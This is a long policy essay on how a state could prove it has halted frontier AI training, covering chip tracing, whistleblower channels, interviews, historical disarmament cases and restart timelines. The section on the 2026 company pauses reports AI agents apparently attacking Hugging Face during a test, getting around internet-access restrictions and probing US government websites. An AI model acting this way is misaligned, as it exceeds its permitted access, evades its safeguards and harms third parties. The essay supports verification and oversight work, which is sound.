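Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because one training run can span several data centers. Chip production also depends on very few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Investigators could start with the number of chips produced, subtract those they can locate or confirm as scrapped, and treat the rest as the most a hidden program could have.

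Published data do not yet show who owns many of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month.

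This is an upper limit and a poor guide to what a hidden program is likely to have, because most of the untraced chips probably belong to businesses that nobody has asked. Satellite evidence lowers the limit further, because a million chips in one place would need around 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Anyone who had secretly collected that many would have to spread them over perhaps a hundred sites of 10,000 each, and would need a great many people to run them.

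A chip with a known owner can still be part of a secret program. Epoch AI found the buildings that house only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent, and even for these it may not know who is using them. Its entry for the Omaha site names Google as the owner but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group as saying that even a perfect analysis of a building might not reveal who uses it, because companies sometimes keep their rental agreements secret. A government could do the same. To rule this out, the rival would need to see the large cloud companies' rental contracts and billing records, or inspect their sites as well as the program's.

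Only the larger data centers are few enough for inspectors to visit them all. A study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ten teams each visiting two sites a week could cover the larger sites in 4 to 15 months, but would need 10 to 29 years for the full list. Inspecting a single country would take less time, because it has only some of these sites.

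#### The chips that nobody finds

Even an account that covers a high percentage of chips can miss many of them. The American plutonium account had a gap of 2.5 percent after officials had kept it for half a century. The same gap in an account of 20.2 million chips would be about 500,000 chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips if they agreed to do so, partly by using customer records from Nvidia and TSMC. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's chips would be about 300,000, as many as the three example sites have in total.

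The number will grow with the world's supply of chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China, if it began a year before such a deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. That many could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than three weeks. If the supply of chips keeps growing, a state that wants to be believed has a reason to open its records early, while a 1 percent error is still a manageable number of chips.

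A halting state can support its claim by releasing its suppliers from their secrecy agreements and letting the rival compare their records. A false chip count would then have to match the records of several companies. An H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 300,000 of them should match shipments of 1.5 million stacks from the memory makers. Many of these suppliers are in South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which makes it harder for Washington to alter their records, though Beijing may not regard them as neutral. The United States would find it harder to check China, which can buy from its own chip makers.

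Chip accounting is almost useless for finding small research groups. A cluster of about eight H100s is enough for a good deal of research into algorithms, but Scher considers it effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Probably only the people using such a cluster know what it is used for.

### People who would know

Scher's paper on verifying a halt to AI research lists 28 mechanisms, some of which prevent violations more than they detect them. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for watching organizations that have declared themselves, five for checking what known chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against covert projects. They are also among the few mechanisms that governments could use now.

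| Mechanism | Could governments use it now? | Difficulty when the staff are sworn to secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Yes | Telling a foreign government may be a serious crime |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Yes | They may have orders to deny that a program exists |
| Traditional intelligence gathering | Yes | None in law, but the state protects its secrets against it |
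| Statements signed by several employees | Yes, but weak against a capable cheat | The names of the signatories may be classified |
| International search warrants and inspections | Precedents exist; the states would have to agree on a procedure | Inspectors might see unrelated secrets |
| Polygraphs | Yes, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable | Examiners could ask only agreed questions |
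| Automated review of research code | Tools exist, but need adapting and protection from tampering | Works only on code the state hands over |
| Checks on what chips are computing | Mostly not | Works only on chips the state has declared |
| Proof of which data trained a model | No | Works only on models the state has declared |

The methods that are ready now rely mainly on what people say, which is the evidence a secret program is least able to give, because its people cannot speak freely. The methods that rely on machines still need years of work, and most of them would monitor only sites the rival already knows about.

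#### Whistleblowers

The more people a hidden program would need, the more strongly a lack of reports suggests that it doesn't exist. Suppose each employee has a 1-in-500 chance of reporting the program in a given year. With 500 employees, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one report, so a year without any would lower a rival's estimate that the program exists from 30 percent to 14 percent. With 50 employees, the chance of a report is under 10 percent, and the estimate would fall only to 28 percent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* applies this reasoning to a training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites. Each site would need visits from technicians, and the state could not be sure that all of them would keep quiet. Splitting a program into sites too small to detect by satellite can therefore make it easier to find by other means.

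The calculation assumes that people have a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might punish whistleblowers or block or alter their messages. To prevent this, staff could visit a place where they can talk privately with the rival's representatives. If everyone goes, a visit does not mark anyone as an informer. Baker and colleagues think this would be impractical for a company like TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, but a halted program with a few hundred could do it.

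They also suggest that the two sides agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. She could describe a violation in general terms and give enough information to investigate it, but could not hand over models, data or code. For a program under special access rules, this agreement would need the force of law. American whistleblower laws direct reports to inspectors general and Congress, and an engineer who took the same facts to a Chinese official could be prosecuted for espionage. The state would have to release its staff from their secrecy agreements on this one subject.

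Rewards could encourage insiders to report a second program. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If a halting state had put $9 billion of chips in escrow, a 10 percent share would be $900 million. A reward that large would attract false reports, so payment should depend on inspectors finding the reported site. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An American engineer might be more willing to accept asylum from a neutral country than from China, since moving to China would look like defection.

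#### Interviews

Inspectors can start an interview themselves, without waiting for an employee to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. But a researcher is unlikely to reveal a secret program in front of an official of the state that runs it, so a representative of a third country would be a better choice.

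A denial is stronger evidence when someone who knew about a second program would have been more likely to admit it. Suppose such a person would reveal the program in one interview out of ten. One denial would lower a rival's suspicion from 30 percent to 28 percent. Ten denials would lower it to 13 percent, if all ten people would have known about the program and their answers were independent. If their superiors had given them a cover story, ten matching denials might be no stronger evidence than one.

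Secret programs divide up their work, which makes it hard to find people who would have known about a second one. Researchers in the halted program could have spent years there without hearing of a parallel effort. The rival should therefore also ask to meet people whose jobs cut across programs, such as those who buy chips, arrange power supplies, approve secret budgets or issue clearances. A government will be most reluctant to produce these officials, because they know about many programs unrelated to AI. To limit what these officials reveal, the government could let each one say only whether he or she knew of any training above the limit since a given date.

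Baker and colleagues propose several ways to check that interviewees are who the state says they are. Their publications and social media accounts should match their jobs, they should know what someone in that role would know, and the number of people the state has declared should be normal for the work. Former employees are useful too. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, few enough that an intelligence service could notice if several dozen well-known ones stopped publishing and could not explain where they worked.

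#### Orders from the top

A leader can make staff's silence stronger evidence that there is no second program by changing what they expect to happen if they speak. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher cites this as a model for leaders who want to discourage covert AI projects. A president could similarly declare that taking part in a second program is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders, and that no secrecy agreement covers it. A cheating government could issue the same order, but would risk its own staff refusing to take part or reporting the program.

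Signed statements work in a similar way. Scher describes having at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The statements take little effort to collect, but Scher doubts that they would stop a highly competent cheat. They would be more useful if signing a false one carried a prison sentence, as certifying false company accounts can for American executives.

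#### When the researchers are machines

All this evidence loses value as AI systems take over more of the work. A program that needed 500 researchers might come to need 20 people and many copies of a model, leaving far fewer people who could report it to inspectors or be interviewed by them. Scher argues that once models can do most AI research themselves, a hidden program needs only computing power. The rival would then have to depend much more on chip accounting, which is weakest for small clusters.

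Inspectors could still review training code at declared sites. A hidden group with a small cluster may find a promising method but lack the chips to confirm it at full scale. If it used a declared site to do so, inspectors might notice an unpublished method in the code. Unexplained improvement in a state's known models would be another clue, but it would not be proof, because testers cannot yet predict how capable a model should be from the resources that went into it. Neither check would reveal a group that kept both its research and its models on hidden chips.

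### Combining evidence that fails in different ways

If two searches are independent, the rival can multiply their chances of missing a hidden program. Two searches that each have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden program would together have a 25 percent chance of missing it. If the rival initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that such a program existed, finding nothing in both searches would lower that estimate to about 10 percent.

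Satellite images and power records are not independent in this sense, because both work well on large sites and badly on small ones. Suppose a hidden program is equally likely to use a large site or a small one, and each method finds 90 percent of large sites and 10 percent of small ones. Each method then finds half of all programs on average, but together they miss 1 percent of the large sites and 81 percent of the small ones, or 41 percent overall. Suspicion falls only to about 15 percent, and nearly all of that is suspicion of a small site.

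The rival learns much more from a new kind of evidence than from more of the same kind. A third physical search with the same weakness would lower its suspicion from 15 percent to between 13 and 14 percent. Interviews with a 50 percent chance of exposing a program of either size would lower it to 8 percent. A state that has the political support for only one more concession should therefore probably allow interviews with its people instead of offering another set of power records.

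## How earlier claims to have stopped were judged

No government has had to prove that it halted an AI program, but several have had to prove that they gave up secret weapons. Iraq's claim was mostly true, but its enemies did not believe it. The Soviet Union lied for most of two decades about complying with a treaty it had signed. Nuclear powers have twice stopped testing their weapons. Those pauses are closer to stopping large training runs because outsiders could watch for the explosions.

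### South Africa's six bombs

By late 1989 South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and by September workers had melted down the bombs' explosive material, highly enriched uranium, and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa then declared this uranium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without saying that it came from bombs.

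At first, therefore, inspectors were only checking an inventory. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they found no evidence that the list of sites was incomplete. They had asked to see Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a metal building about 20 meters wide. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors saw no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa had never carried one out there, but it had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s. Although inspectors could go wherever they asked, they learned little while their hosts were hiding what a site had been for.

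The amount of uranium was a better clue. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, a former inspector recalls that South Africa had more uranium than its research reactor could have needed for fuel. He was relieved when de Klerk admitted the reason, because otherwise the IAEA would have had to raise it.

De Klerk told parliament on March 24, 1993, that the weapons had existed and were gone, and he invited the IAEA to check. A week earlier he had ordered officials to destroy the program's documents, and they finished the day before his speech. Destroying them could easily have ruined his claim, but it survived because the plant that enriched the uranium had kept its own records.

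#### Reconstructing 15 years of production

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosion, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Inspectors wanted to compare the amount of highly enriched uranium that South Africa's plant could have made with the amount the country had declared. If the plant had made much more than that, some could still be hidden.

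The obvious check is whether the uranium-235 entering the plant equals the uranium-235 leaving it in the product and the waste. In 1992 the figures did not match. In PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, an inspector explains that most of the material had gone into the waste, which the plant had not measured carefully because it thought the waste was worthless.

The team therefore used hand calculators to reconstruct the plant's operation from its daily records. They compared electricity use, when each stage was running, and the registers of uranium entering and leaving. The rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but it had kept about 15 years' worth. Forensic experts from several countries dated samples of the paper and ink. One inspector had already concluded that the records were genuine because they showed their writers' personal habits, which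 he thought nobody could fake.

In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA wrote that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's probable output was consistent with the declared amount, but it did not claim to have proved this.

An AI program could keep similar records of its electricity use, chip failures, training jobs and saved models. A forger would have to make thousands of routine entries consistent with one another. But the age of paper from 1978 can be tested physically, whereas a program can generate a computer log with any date in seconds. The sealed fingerprints described earlier could replace the ink test, provided the program had started publishing them before it needed anyone's trust.

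#### Checking the bombs themselves

Inspectors also examined the remains of the weapons. South Africa had kept some parts, as well as logbooks of how it built each device. The identification numbers on the parts matched the logbooks and the handwritten lists of what workers had dismantled. But nobody had recorded how much ordinary uranium the program had used, or the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had built only to demonstrate that it could make one.

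South Africa also put two subjects off limits, its foreign suppliers and the aircraft and missiles that could have carried the bombs. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, says these limits did not generally prevent the team from doing its job. Kelley was the only IAEA employee with an American nuclear weapons clearance, so he served in effect as a human information barrier, conducting the interviews that touched on bomb design and giving the agency his conclusions without the details. The team could visit any site it asked for and interview almost anyone.

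The two sides agreed that the test shafts would count as "useless" if restoring them was harder or more expensive than digging new ones. Workers filled the shafts with sand and reinforced concrete in July 1993 while inspectors watched. The same standard would work for a dismantled computing cluster, but not for a deleted model.

#### Who believed it

The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written five days after de Klerk's speech, reported that Australia called the disclosure exemplary. But the African National Congress (ANC), which would win power the next year, doubted that all the bomb-grade uranium was gone. *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes a dispute over the declaration that began before the speech, between the CIA director's Nonproliferation Center, which was suspicious, and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which thought the evidence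 inconclusive. The bureau considered a secret underground store very unlikely and thought South Africa had more probably sent any hidden uranium abroad.

After the ANC took power, it had access to the files and staff of the government whose claim it had doubted, and good reason to expose that government. According to Richelson, no evidence of deception had emerged by 2006. A change of government is a useful check on such claims, but inspectors cannot arrange one.

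Still, the IAEA did not include South Africa among the countries whose nuclear material it judged to be entirely in peaceful use until its 2010 statement, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. By then most of the evidence from 1993 had disappeared. The IAEA had locked away its detailed findings and shared them with no member state. Kelley writes that when people looked for the findings in 2004, they could find almost nothing. Some records turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

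### One honest renunciation and one false one

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Army destroyed its stocks by early 1973, and part of Fort Detrick, the center of the program, became a cancer research institute. The announcement, the orders and much of the destruction were public, but no foreign inspectors checked the destruction.

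America's allies accepted its claim to have ended its biological weapons program, but many people in the Soviet program did not. Ken Alibek, who became one of the Soviet program's senior managers, later recalled that his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviet Union false information suggesting that the American program had continued in secret. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work at about the same time, although nobody has shown that the false information caused this. A government that wants others to believe it has stopped a program should make sure its intelligence agencies are not spreading false evidence that the program continues.

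Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement, when he toured former American weapons sites and saw that the program had ended.

Nixon's claim that the United States had ended its biological weapons program was almost completely true. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order to destroy such material. The toxin was not a weapons program, but it shows that officials can fail to carry out a presidential order fully. In a halted AI program, an engineer might similarly keep a copy of the best model on a portable drive.

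#### The program behind the treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing and producing biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, but at about the same time its leaders decided to expand their program and use genetic engineering to make germs more suitable for war, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to be civilian.

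The Soviet Union's only evidence that it had stopped developing biological weapons was its signature on the Biological Weapons Convention and its denials, which were mostly accepted for several years. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States and persuaded several scientists. Matthew Meselson, who had found it plausible, later led the study that disproved it, showing in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

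Before that study, the strongest evidence came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and in May 1990 the British and American governments privately accused Moscow of violating the treaty. When Alibek brought Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov the program's draft reply, Karpov told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true", according to CISSM (2019), a research center at the University of Maryland.

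President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and said he had ordered the program to stop. Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm that it did. Zilinskas reports that the military institutes remain closed to outsiders, the documents are still secret, and senior officials under Vladimir Putin again say the program was purely defensive. He adds that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. Interviews with them could reveal what their institutes had done, but not everything the military was planning.

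This case is a poor guide to whether a state could hide large training runs, because germ research needs only modest laboratories that can look like vaccine institutes. It is a better guide to algorithm research, which is also easy to hide.

### Iraq destroyed the weapons and the proof

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise the destruction of the weapons. Iraq declared only some of its weapons. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, keeping few records.

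Iraq then admitted in stages what it had done. In March 1992 it acknowledged secretly destroying missiles and chemical weapons. Until July 1995 it denied having made biological weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Each admission was probably closer to the truth than the last, but it also showed that the previous "full" declaration had been false.

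In January 2003 Iraq was still saying it had made about 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that he had seen no convincing evidence of the destruction. Iraq dug up fragments of old bombs and offered to test the soil where it said it had poured the anthrax away. Such tests could show that someone had dumped anthrax there, but not reliably how much.

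The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no sign that production had resumed. Iraq's central claim had been true for more than a decade, although troops did find chemical shells from before 1991.

The missing records were only one cause of the war. The American government had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, and its intelligence agencies made serious mistakes. But the missing records made the true claim look false, because a cheating state would also have had none to show. Suppose one in five honest states loses its records, and three in five cheating states do. A rival that first put the chance of cheating at 30 percent would raise it to 56 percent on learning that the records were gone.

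Iraq also had its own reasons to leave doubts. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam wanted Iran to think that he might still have such weapons. The United States acted on that ambiguity. Fear inside the government added to the doubts. The investigators reported that scientists had poured out some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and for years were too frightened to say so.

Officials could make the same mistake with a secret AI program in an afternoon. Out of embarrassment or fear of leaks, they might wipe its disks and crush its chips before telling anyone that it had existed. They would have stopped the program, but they would also have destroyed the best evidence that they had.

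### Libya handed over the equipment

Libya announced on December 19, 2003, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. It had been negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States since March. That October, officials had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so the Libyan government knew that Britain and the United States had good intelligence but could not be sure how much they knew.

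British and American experts visited Libya's weapons sites before it announced that it would give up its weapons programs, and the IAEA visited within days of the announcement. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 metric tons of documents and equipment to Tennessee, and more left by sea in March. The documents included designs for a nuclear bomb, which Kelley traces to the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The American and British governments accepted Libya's claim quickly, and the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions that year.

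Removing the equipment made Libya's claim easier to believe than a promise to lock it up would have, because Libya could not restart with centrifuges that were in Tennessee. Libya was also giving up relatively little, since its nuclear program was years from producing a bomb and many of the centrifuge parts were still in boxes. A state with a working AGI program would be giving up much more.

Libya had not declared all of its chemical weapons. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government found several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent and reported them to international inspectors. As in South Africa, it took a change of government to reveal what inspectors had not learned during years of cooperation. Nobody has found a comparable omission in Libya's account of its nuclear program.

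### Two halts to nuclear testing

The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of October 1958, when they began talks with the Soviet Union on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped too. Each government promised only to refrain from testing, and none admitted inspectors.

Outsiders could detect most nuclear tests from a distance because atmospheric tests spread radioactive dust and underground tests shake the ground. The doubtful cases were small underground tests, which could look like earthquakes. Daley describes how "cavity decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground hole to muffle the shock, became a political argument against a test ban. The technique was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents of a ban chose the assumptions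 that made cheating look easiest. Critics of a training halt could make similarly selective assumptions about small clusters and disguised training runs.

All three governments appear to have kept the promise as most people understood it. However, the United States secretly carried out about 35 experiments at Los Alamos in 1960 and 1961 in which a nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. American officials did not count these as weapons tests. The Soviet government might have disagreed, and the two sides had no written definition to settle the question.

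The halt ended with little warning when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, then exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest in history. President Kennedy later said that the preparations must have begun long before the announcement, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. American intelligence had not given him clear warning. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union, but only underground and on a small scale.

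Other governments could check that testing had stopped, but not that it would not resume. They would face the same problem with a data center whose machines had been switched off.

#### The Soviet halt of 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a second halt in July 1985. He said the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, calling the offer propaganda and saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt.

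In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. American scientists had the first instruments running in July. Stations inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than stations abroad could. They also revealed few secrets, because they recorded ground vibrations and gave the Americans no access to weapons or laboratories.

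The Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons, and American officials did not seriously claim otherwise. But believing in the halt did not change American policy, because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing for its own reasons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and then required American monitors to switch off their instruments during tests, which shows how much their evidence depended on Soviet permission.

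The stations did show that the Soviet government would accept American monitoring equipment on its territory, which many people had thought impossible. A state that had halted its AI program could start similarly by allowing meters on the power supply of one declared site, before it was ready to let outsiders into the machine rooms.

### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. Each made a public claim about training that outsiders could not see, though neither was ending a secret government program.

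On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered only training meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

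In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models. News reports disagreed about the cause. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) linked the pause to an incident on September 20, in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, so the company itself would judge whether they were sufficient.

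| Claim | What outsiders could check | What rested on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The victim's own evidence; an outside investigation by the research group METR | Whether other incidents had gone unreported |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Very little | Which runs stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned run until August 28 | Nothing directly | That the run existed and had not started |
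| Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments | Very little | Which environments counted as higher-risk |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether customers could use the model | Whether the company went on training or using it internally |

The attack is the best-supported claim in the table because the victim, another company, had its own evidence. OpenAI's account was also embarrassing, and people tend to believe a company that admits something against its interests. The shelved release cost OpenAI sales but, like Anthropic's earlier delay of Claude, provides little evidence about training.

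There is no evidence that either company lied. Both had plausible safety reasons to pause, and many employees would have known if the training had continued. But a two-week pause is long enough to matter, because one of the example sites could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Two weeks is also far too short for an investigation that starts from scratch. The IAEA needed nearly two years to reach its main conclusions about South Africa, so only someone already inside could have checked OpenAI's pause while it lasted.

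#### What embedded evaluators would add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed outside evaluators in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to embedding them in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

How much an embedded evaluator would help to prove a pause depends on the terms of her access. If she could read the logs of training jobs, she would know whether a particular run had stopped. If she could also talk to engineers in private, she could ask whether the logs were complete. She might notice that a model had improved while its training was supposedly on hold. She would already know what normal work looked like, which inspectors arriving after an incident would have to learn.

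She would need the right to publish findings the company disliked, and someone other than the company should be able to renew or end her appointment. Even then, she would see only what the company ran on systems she knew about, so she could not rule out work at a contractor or on chips rented under another name.

In a classified program, embedded evaluators would face the same limits as the cleared auditors discussed earlier. A rival would probably see them as part of the government that cleared them, unless the rival had helped choose them.

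### What separated the believed claims from the others

The table compares the five weapons programs on the kinds of evidence that mattered most.

| | South Africa | US biological | Soviet biological | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 15 years of plant records | Public orders | None | Few, and late | Handed over |
| Access to people | Wide | Little for 22 years | None until defections | Staff afraid to talk | Wide |
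| Physical remains | Uranium and numbered parts | Converted buildings | Hidden | Buried fragments | Shipped abroad |
| Independent checker | IAEA | None | None | UN inspectors | IAEA |
| Visible change of policy | Joined the nuclear treaty | Renounced the weapons | Signed a treaty | None | Renounced the weapons |
| Did rivals or skeptics believe it? | Most, in time | Many Soviet insiders did not | Many did at first | No | Yes |
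| Was it true? | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Almost entirely | No | Mostly | Yes for nuclear; some chemical shells remained |

No single row of the table explains the results. Independent inspectors visited Iraq for years, but its enemies still did not believe it had ended its weapons programs. The United States and the Soviet Union both publicly renounced biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly continued its program.

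South Africa and Libya offered several kinds of evidence that inspectors could check against each other. In South Africa, the uranium matched the plant's records, the parts matched the logbooks, and staff could explain the gaps. A false account would have had to pass all of these checks. Inspectors in Iraq had fragments but no records, and the staff were afraid, so they had little to compare the fragments with. These cases fit the earlier calculation that a new kind of evidence adds more than extra evidence of the same kind.

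A government's claim to have stopped was easier to believe when a change of policy gave it a reason to stop. South Africa's war in Angola was over and apartheid was ending, so its bombs had lost whatever purpose they had. Libya wanted an end to sanctions. Outsiders could see why both countries would want to give up their weapons, but it was harder to see why Iraq would, because its government and its enemies had not changed. A government that suddenly halted an AGI program while still describing AI as a race it had to win would have trouble explaining why it had stopped.

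The timing of admissions also mattered. South Africa hid its bombs from inspectors for more than a year, but then admitted everything at once. Iraq made partial admissions, often after inspectors or defectors had exposed something. When a government has been caught revising its "final" account several times, people will expect another revision.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Five programs and two testing halts are too few to show which kind of evidence matters most. They are also all cases where the truth came out, usually because a government fell, an insider defected or an army invaded. A state that claimed to end a program but hid it would be missing from the table or listed as honest. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, while weaker earlier ones repeatedly missed undeclared sites. That record leaves out any violations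 that were never discovered.

South Africa, Iraq and Libya were also much weaker than the countries pressing them to open up. A state that halts an AGI program is likely to be a great power, and the two great powers in the table accepted no routine inspections of their biological programs. Russia could keep its military institutes closed after 1992 because no other country could force it to open them.

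Uranium was also easier for inspectors to account for than an AI model would be. Enriching it takes a large plant and years of work, and the same kilogram cannot be in two vaults at once. When the IAEA found the amount it expected, it had good reason to think that little was missing. With AI, a state could declare one copy of a model and keep another on a hidden computer. An audit like South Africa's could estimate how much training a program had done and where its chips had gone, but it could not show how many copies of the resulting model exist.

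## Keeping the halt believable, answering alarms and resuming

In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with almost no warning, ending a halt that other governments had been able to confirm from abroad. An AI program could restart just as suddenly. A rival can relax only if it would notice a restart early enough to respond.

### Timely warning

American nuclear law calls this idea "timely warning". Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, officials deciding whether another country may extract plutonium from American-supplied fuel must give foremost consideration to whether the United States would learn of any diversion "well in advance of the time" at which the country could turn the material into a bomb. The wording appears in GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office.

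The law did not say how many days' warning would be timely, so officials could count their trust in a government as part of the warning. GAO found the executive branch's interpretation legally permissible. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, calls the history from 1978 to 1996 one of "systematic dismantling". Two governments that agree on a halt should therefore specify in writing how many days' warning counts as timely.

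The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, of the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and of less enriched uranium within a year. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection should take about as long as converting the material into bomb parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. A rival should make the same pessimistic assumption about a halted AI program, whose training code and data may be ready to use.

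For such a program, a warning is timely if

detection time + response time < restart time + training time

Restart time runs from the day the state begins preparing to resume until forbidden training begins. Training time runs from then until the training produces something the rival fears. Detection time also starts on the first day of preparation, so a state that has to bring in trucks and electricians before it can train gives its rival a chance to notice before training begins.

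### How long a restart would take

No government has publicly halted and restarted a large AI cluster, so the restart times in the table are rough estimates. One useful comparison is xAI's cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, built in Memphis in 2024. xAI and Nvidia said the project took 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

| What the state has done | Rough restart time | What takes the time |
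|---|---|---|
| Left the chips idle | Minutes to hours | Loading a saved model |
| Switched the chips off | Days to two weeks | Restarting the cooling and replacing failed parts |
| Removed the network equipment | About a month if the state kept it, longer if not | Reconnecting and testing tens of thousands of links |
| Removed the transformers | Weeks if the state kept them, a year or more if not | Ordering and installing new ones |
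| Moved the chips into storage | One to four months | Transport, installation and testing |
| Destroyed the chips | A year or more | Buying new ones |
| Dispersed the staff | Weeks for a small core, months for a full team | Recalling people and relearning unwritten skills |

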